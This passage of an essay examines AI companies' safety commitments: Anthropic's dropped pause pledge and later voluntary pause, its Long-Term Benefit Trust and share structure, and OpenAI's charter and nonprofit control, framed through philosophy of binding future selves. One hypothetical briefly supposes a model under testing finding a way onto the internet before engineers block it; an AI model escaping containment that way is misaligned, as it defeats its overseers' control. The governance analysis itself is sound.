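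A company can also change its values by changing its staff. Karnofsky says he never wanted responsible developers to slow down alone, so the revision did not require him to change his mind, but he did not work at Anthropic when it made the pledge. To tell whether the company's values changed, we would need to know what Amodei and the directors of 2023 thought they would do if their rivals refused to follow them. The policy they signed suggests that they would have paused, but it cannot show whether they all meant it.

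### What had it learned?

Anthropic says experience showed that the old policy was badly designed. If so, the friend should hand back the papers, as she should when the charity turns out to be a fraud. To support this explanation, Anthropic needs to show that it learned something after 2023 that would have led it to write the pledge differently had it known this at the time.

Anthropic has a strong case about measuring risk. It had expected tests to show when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that they pose little risk. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Karnofsky adds that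 Anthropic adopted its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution and still had no compelling evidence of high danger more than nine months later.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other companies into acting. A threshold that nobody can be sure has been crossed will not do this. If Anthropic had known in 2023 how unclear the tests would be, it would surely have written a different policy. It is less clear that it would have given up the pause, because the policy already required staff to stop training and investigate when they were unsure.

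Anthropic also learned that its promises changed how people worked when the goal was difficult but possible. Karnofsky says the policy got many different teams to cooperate on making models harder to misuse for biological and chemical weapons, and he doubts they would otherwise have done it so well. The requirements for the highest levels had no such effect because nobody could see how to meet them. For example, stopping the most capable state-backed hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible", according to a report by the research organization RAND that Anthropic quotes. Staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make gradual improvements and hope that they would not need to meet the standard soon.

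But Karnofsky says he already thought in 2023 that security of this kind would be out of reach if powerful AI came very soon. He supported asking for it anyway, expecting companies to object to anything they could not do and to work something out later.

The same problem arises with politics and rivals. Anthropic cites slow government action and a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety. Karnofsky agrees about the climate but says it was neither a recent discovery nor the main reason for the change. Anthropic also knew when it wrote the pledge that rivals might not follow, and addressed this in a footnote. If the Anthropic of 2026 could tell the Anthropic of 2023 that careless competitors were close behind, the Anthropic of 2023 could reply that it had already considered this. Karnofsky could point out that METR's original proposal allowed companies to continue if others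 raced ahead, but the proposal also expected those companies to tell the authorities openly that their own work was no longer safe, and Anthropic has not said that.

Learning is a much better explanation of why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds than of why it stopped promising to pause. Williams and Freund consider two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it believed this would leave it unable to do safety research at the forefront. Or it could have kept the pledge and used the exception for rivals, but it would then have been tempted to play down the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first, but came to prefer an openly explained revision to a promise that the company would not keep.

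They also think Anthropic could have promised more than it did, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. A company that had only learned that its old promise was unworkable might be expected to look for the strongest one that would work.

### Was there ever a bond?

One critic argued that the old policy never really said when Anthropic would pause, because it left out the most important condition, which was whether the leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. If they did not, they could change the policy, and the critic wrote that this is "not how commitments work."

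Three things would support this reading: a power to revise the pledge, no outsider who could enforce it, and signs that its makers understood it this way from the start. The first two are easy to find. The pledge resembles a version of the Russian's document that he could revoke whenever he liked, provided he discussed it with his wife first. Schelling's point that a person can always release herself from a promise to herself also applies to a company.

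The third is harder to find, because Anthropic wrote the 2023 policy as though it would be bound by it. The policy describes the level 3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints". It says that the document will change over time, but that most changes should be small, and the only substantial loosening it describes is for an extreme emergency. If Anthropic thought of the pledge as a statement of current intentions, this wording was misleading.

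Karnofsky objects to the claim that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, since revising it took a year of hard work. Williams and Freund note that the change has also led some people to lose trust in Anthropic's commitments, and that they may now doubt the new ones. Similarly, the smoker's friends are less likely to believe her the next time she says she has quit.

The pledge seems to have bound Anthropic, but only weakly. It was strong enough to get the level 3 safeguards built, which was worth something, but it relied on embarrassment, which is easier to bear when a company can publish a reasonable argument for changing course. Anthropic could have abandoned the pledge without anyone acting in bad faith. It would help to know what the company told employees and investors about the pledge when they joined, and whether anyone inside corrected them when they compared it to Ulysses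 tying himself to the mast.

A weak commitment can also be broken for any of the other reasons, so this reading is compatible with them. It means only that Anthropic did not have to establish which reason applied before releasing itself from the pledge. If the friend holding the woman's papers had been an employee she could dismiss, it would hardly have mattered whether she came to the door drunk, converted or better informed.

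### A pause without a pledge

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like this one would make any leading AI company pause alone for long. Later in the year, Anthropic delayed some of its most important work, though its old pledge no longer bound it. How much we can learn about leaders' judgment from a pause like this depends on what prompted it.

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it is still testing has found a way onto the internet. The developer stops training for a week or two while its engineers block the model's access, then resumes.

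Such a pause would show that the developer's leaders can still stop valuable work when something goes wrong, even in a fierce race. But it would be short, and it would follow an identifiable problem that engineers could fix. Anthropic's pledge might have required a pause of several years when nothing had gone wrong, because tests could no longer show that a model was safe. Leaders who stop after a failure may still be poor judges of whether to go ahead in the first place. We also hear about it when a company decides to stop, but seldom when it considers stopping and carries on.

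Anthropic's actual pause is closer to the harder case. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan reports that no safety incident prompted the pause, that Anthropic may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

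The rise in the share price suggests that a short pause may cost less than leaders fear, though investors might react very differently to one that lasted years. The announcement also counts against the idea that Anthropic dropped its pledge because it had stopped caring about safety. It is weaker evidence on whether the company needed the 2023 pledge, which was supposed to work even if the people in charge did not want to pause. Amodei chose when to pause and for how long, and Anthropic can resume when it is satisfied.

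## Binding the successors who will run Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei decided when Anthropic would pause, but one day somebody else will make that decision. A later chief executive might reason well, face no unusual pressure, and care less about safety than Amodei does. A pledge by today's leaders is weak protection against such a person, who never made it and may feel free to revise it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried a stronger protection by giving a separate body power over whoever runs the company.

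### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company did not think this was enough. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the law allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it.

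Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the solution, which they helped design as the company's outside lawyers. The trustees hold special shares, called Class T, which are worth almost nothing but carry the right to elect directors. At first they could elect one of five directors, and later a majority. The company chose the original trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company. According to Anthropic, they have no financial stake in the company and are paid only for their time.

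The trustees' main power is to choose and remove Anthropic's directors, who could then replace the chief executive. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the company's stock-market filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The Trust now fills four of the board's seven seats, but *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), reports that one of the four was empty in early October 2026. The Trust's three directors could then have tied with the other three, and the chief executive normally breaks a tie. The Trust also had a vacancy among its own members. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists its four members that month as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security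 think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

One Anthropic employee, explaining online why the Trust matters, said they trust the present leaders but want something binding to stop the company from leaning further towards its shareholders as the years pass, "financial stakes rise, and new people take leadership roles". New leaders may have different values, and rising stakes can distort anyone's judgment, including that of the present leaders. A critic replied that the Trust has great legal power but seems to use little of it, and suggested that it needs full-time trustees and its own staff.

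### Who can overrule the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe terms under which stockholders could change the Trust with the trustees' consent, or without it if a large enough supermajority agreed. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the founders expected the need for commitment to increase as the technology became more powerful. The agreement containing the details was still not public in October 2026.

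*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. The company's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for that sale, describes a new share that gives the seven founders control of most shareholder votes.

| Shares | Who holds them | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Trust | Four of the seven directors |
| Class F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
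| Class A | Public investors and the founders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The founders' share expires once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which is based on an early copy of the filing, refers to the co-founders "or their successors". If successors count toward the minimum of three, the founders' share could continue after the founders themselves have left.

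This arrangement restricts later leaders more than present ones, which makes sense if the founders are, in the filing's words, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It makes less sense as protection against the pressure of rising stakes, because the founders will feel that pressure too, and they and their employees can remove the restraint when they do.

The trustees will change too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, says the original trustees largely came from effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI catastrophes. Two of the four trustees in office in October 2026 had joined that year, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Beck raised the same problem about the Russian's wife, who would also be twenty years older when she had to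 refuse her husband.

### OpenAI's charter and its nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to the charter, the promise might typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

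A later leader who cared mainly about winning could escape this promise without breaking it, by deciding that the rival does not share OpenAI's values. The charter named nobody outside OpenAI to make that judgment, and few companies believe their closest competitor shares their values.

The nonprofit's control was a firmer restraint. In 2019, OpenAI moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's directors still controlled the subsidiary, and their only obligation was to the mission, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*. Investors agreed to limit their returns, in some cases to as much as a hundred times their investment.

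In November 2023, the directors used their control to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and can veto some decisions, although it owns only 26% of the shares. The business became a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns. A cap makes extreme risks less tempting because investors gain nothing from profits above it. With a cap of a hundred times the investment, however, Microsoft's $13 billion could have grown to $1.3 trillion before reaching the limit.

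Elon Musk, who helped to fund OpenAI in its early years, sued Altman and the company in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its mission by working with Microsoft. In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) treats the case as a disagreement about how to build a powerful technology, and notes that both men chose to fight it out through the law of charities and corporations. The case also shows how hard it is to find somebody suitable to defend an organization's original purpose, since Musk had been there at the start but owned a rival AI company by the time he sued.

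According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, normally only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, does not let donors do so. An attorney general acts for the public, so giving that office the power to sue is close to having the Russian's wife make her promise to the peasants. No such outsider can enforce the terms of Anthropic's Trust. The company and some long-standing stockholders can, but according to the chapter, stockholders would probably never sue trustees for allowing something dangerous and profitable.

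### Drifting towards profit

The chapter argues that both companies will probably drift towards profit despite these arrangements. It borrows the idea of "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about ordinary public companies. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company at a high price and plans to raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that her few shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she sells. Managers who want to keep their jobs foresee this and pollute before any bidder arrives.

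The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. According to the chapter, the companies instead need protection from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers they pay partly in shares. AI companies pay this way because they need scarce skills and enormous amounts of computing power and cannot easily pay for all of it in cash. Superstakeholders want profits as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

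On the chapter's interpretation, Altman returned because the directors had to give way, even though they had no shareholders to answer to. Employees stood to make a great deal of money from a planned sale of their shares. OpenAI's value in such sales had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, but after the firing some investors considered valuing their holdings at zero. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone who wanted to leave, and it also ran the servers that OpenAI depended on.

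The chapter's account of what happened is admittedly speculative. Many employees may have trusted Altman more than the directors, which would have produced the same threat to leave. But the episode reveals a weakness in this kind of bond. The directors had neither lost their reason nor changed their values, and they did what the structure allowed. They failed because the people who disagreed with them could take the company's staff elsewhere.

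Anthropic could have the same problem. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment and offers to finance some of the payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, and that Google bought about $10 billion. Many business partners hold nonvoting shares, but a supplier does not need a vote to threaten to withdraw. Employees have special votes and can also leave. The critic who wanted full-time trustees also suggested that Amodei tell his staff that he would not fight the board if it tried to remove him, and that they should not fight it for him. He would give up little by saying this unless the board actually tried to remove him.

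As one remedy, the chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it does not. But such goals are hard to measure, and a reward that arrives after three years does little about a danger that may take longer to appear. The chapter concludes that if AI is as dangerous as some people believe, the public should not leave the problem to private companies.

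### Guardians who do too much

Most critics fear that bodies like the Trust will be too timid, but Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that they may also be too bold. They use the term "guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Guardians are hard to dismiss, and no pay scheme rewards them for serving the mission well, so they can harm both the investors and the mission.

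The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. This arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In 2021, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor, because it thought the distributor's sales were inconsistent with the mission. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value over a short period. The following year, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the distributor everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

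Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the company, Altman came back, and many of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left, some to found potential competitors. This is weaker evidence than the ice cream case because the researchers might have left anyway, whereas the distributor's permanent licence was a direct result of the board's decision.

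Both theories rely on the events of November 2023. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes directors who were too weak to resist employees and Microsoft, while Fried and Reiter describe directors who were too free to gamble with the company. Both can be right, because the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not enough support to make the dismissal last. People in that position may do nothing for years and then do something drastic that fails.

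Fried and Reiter think Anthropic reduced this risk by allowing a supermajority of stockholders to remove the trustees, a power they call a "kill switch". They acknowledge it also makes the trustees less able to protect the public. Whether the public gains depends on which of the trustees' decisions the stockholders would use it to cancel.

Suppose that Anthropic's leaders make 100 risky decisions, of which 20 are bad enough that the trustees should see that the board blocks them. The board blocks 10 of these, and mistakenly blocks 4 of the other 80. Each correct block saves the public 10 units of harm, and each mistake costs it 4. The trustees then do the public 100 − 16 = 84 units of good. If the people with the kill switch cancel three quarters of all blocks, right or wrong, this falls to 21. In general, if they cancel a share *a* of the correct blocks and a share *b* of the mistaken ones,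 the public gains from the switch only if

100(1 − a) − 16(1 − b) > 84, which means b > 6.25a.

Investors would have to be more than six times as likely to cancel a mistake as to cancel a correct decision. They may not be that discerning, since a block costs them money whether it is right or wrong. The switch looks better if the trustees make more mistakes or if each mistake is a disaster, as Fried and Reiter fear. But their evidence is only two failures, one of which followed twenty years of reasonable success.

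### Binding other people

Elster once treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself. He changed his mind partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view.

Anthropic's structure fits his revised view well. The founders have bound themselves a little, because they can no longer choose most of the board and apparently need the employees' help to overrule the Trust, but they have bound their successors much more.

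Ulysses could bind the man at the mast because he would be that man. The Russian and Margo's earlier self had a weaker claim of the same kind, since each was at least continuous with the person who would bear the consequences. Amodei is not continuous with his successor at all, so he has neither claim. A company survives through its contracts, property and staff, much as a nation survives through its people and institutions in Parfit's comparison. Even if Anthropic is bound and stays the same company, that doesn't give a new chief executive any memory of making its promises or any intention to keep them.

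The successor's approval would not help much either. She will probably resent the Trust if she has different values, and if she is grateful, this may be because the Trust chose most of the directors who chose her. Her approval would then be partly a product of the arrangement it is supposed to justify, like the man's love for the child the government manipulated him into adopting.

### Accepting the job on stated terms

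A candidate to run Anthropic can read the rules, dislike them and work somewhere else, whereas the middle-aged Russian could not decline to be the young man's later self, and Margo could not decline to become the patient to whom her directive applied. Beck's complaint that the young man gave away another self's property also does not apply here, because nobody has a claim to run Anthropic before the board appoints them.

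Acceptance also solves the problem of release, because a chief executive who accepts the company's rules makes a commitment to others as well as to herself. She cannot cancel it just because her values change in office. She can resign, but the rules stay in place for the next person.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the founders are wronging their successors. Investors also have little reason to complain, because the filing warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes will generally not affect the outcome.

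However, a successor who accepts the rules also accepts the rules for changing them. Suppose she persuades enough founders and employees that the Trust has become an obstacle, and they vote to remove it. She would have kept to her terms, but they would have failed to bind the kind of leader they were meant for. Her consent is also no evidence that the terms are good. A chief executive could freely accept a job that required her to ignore safety whenever it reduced profits, and her consent would not reassure anyone outside the company.

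### The people who bear the risk

As with the pledged house and the Russian's estates, the people with the most at stake are outsiders, but an AI company puts far more of them at risk. If a model causes a catastrophe, they suffer regardless of whether the leader who released it was a founder or a successor, was under pressure, or had given up the company's mission for other goals.

They therefore have a reason to want restraints on whoever is in charge, and that reason does not depend on anyone's identity over time. Ulysses's crew had the same kind of reason, because their own lives were in danger. They could decide whether they were permitted to disobey him without knowing which Ulysses was the real one.

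If the Trust exists because outsiders bear the risk, it should be as hard for Anthropic's founders to overrule as for their successors, which is more restraint than the founders have accepted. Someone other than the founders should judge any claim that they are safer than whoever comes next. The claim may be true, but nearly everyone who asks to be an exception believes the same of themselves.

Restraints can also harm the public or fail to protect it. A trustee does harm by blocking a useful medical model, or by causing a crisis that drives careful researchers to a careless rival. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies may achieve little if competitors without guardians take up whatever those guardians reject. Outsiders are entitled to good decisions, and a leader with new values will sometimes make better ones than the founders would have.

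The risk to outsiders also does not show that these particular trustees should hold the power. The public did not choose them and cannot remove them. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals", because they answer only to themselves. A government regulator would have a better claim to act for the public, though it might know less about the technology and respond more slowly.

So, given the risk to outsiders, whether anyone may restrain a company's leaders depends little on the question of selves. But that question does affect what form the restraint should take. A delay or an outside review may be enough to guard against bad judgment under pressure but, as with the pledged house, not against someone who has calmly changed her values. Somebody has to be able to replace such a successor, and to listen to her if she has learned something the founders did not know.
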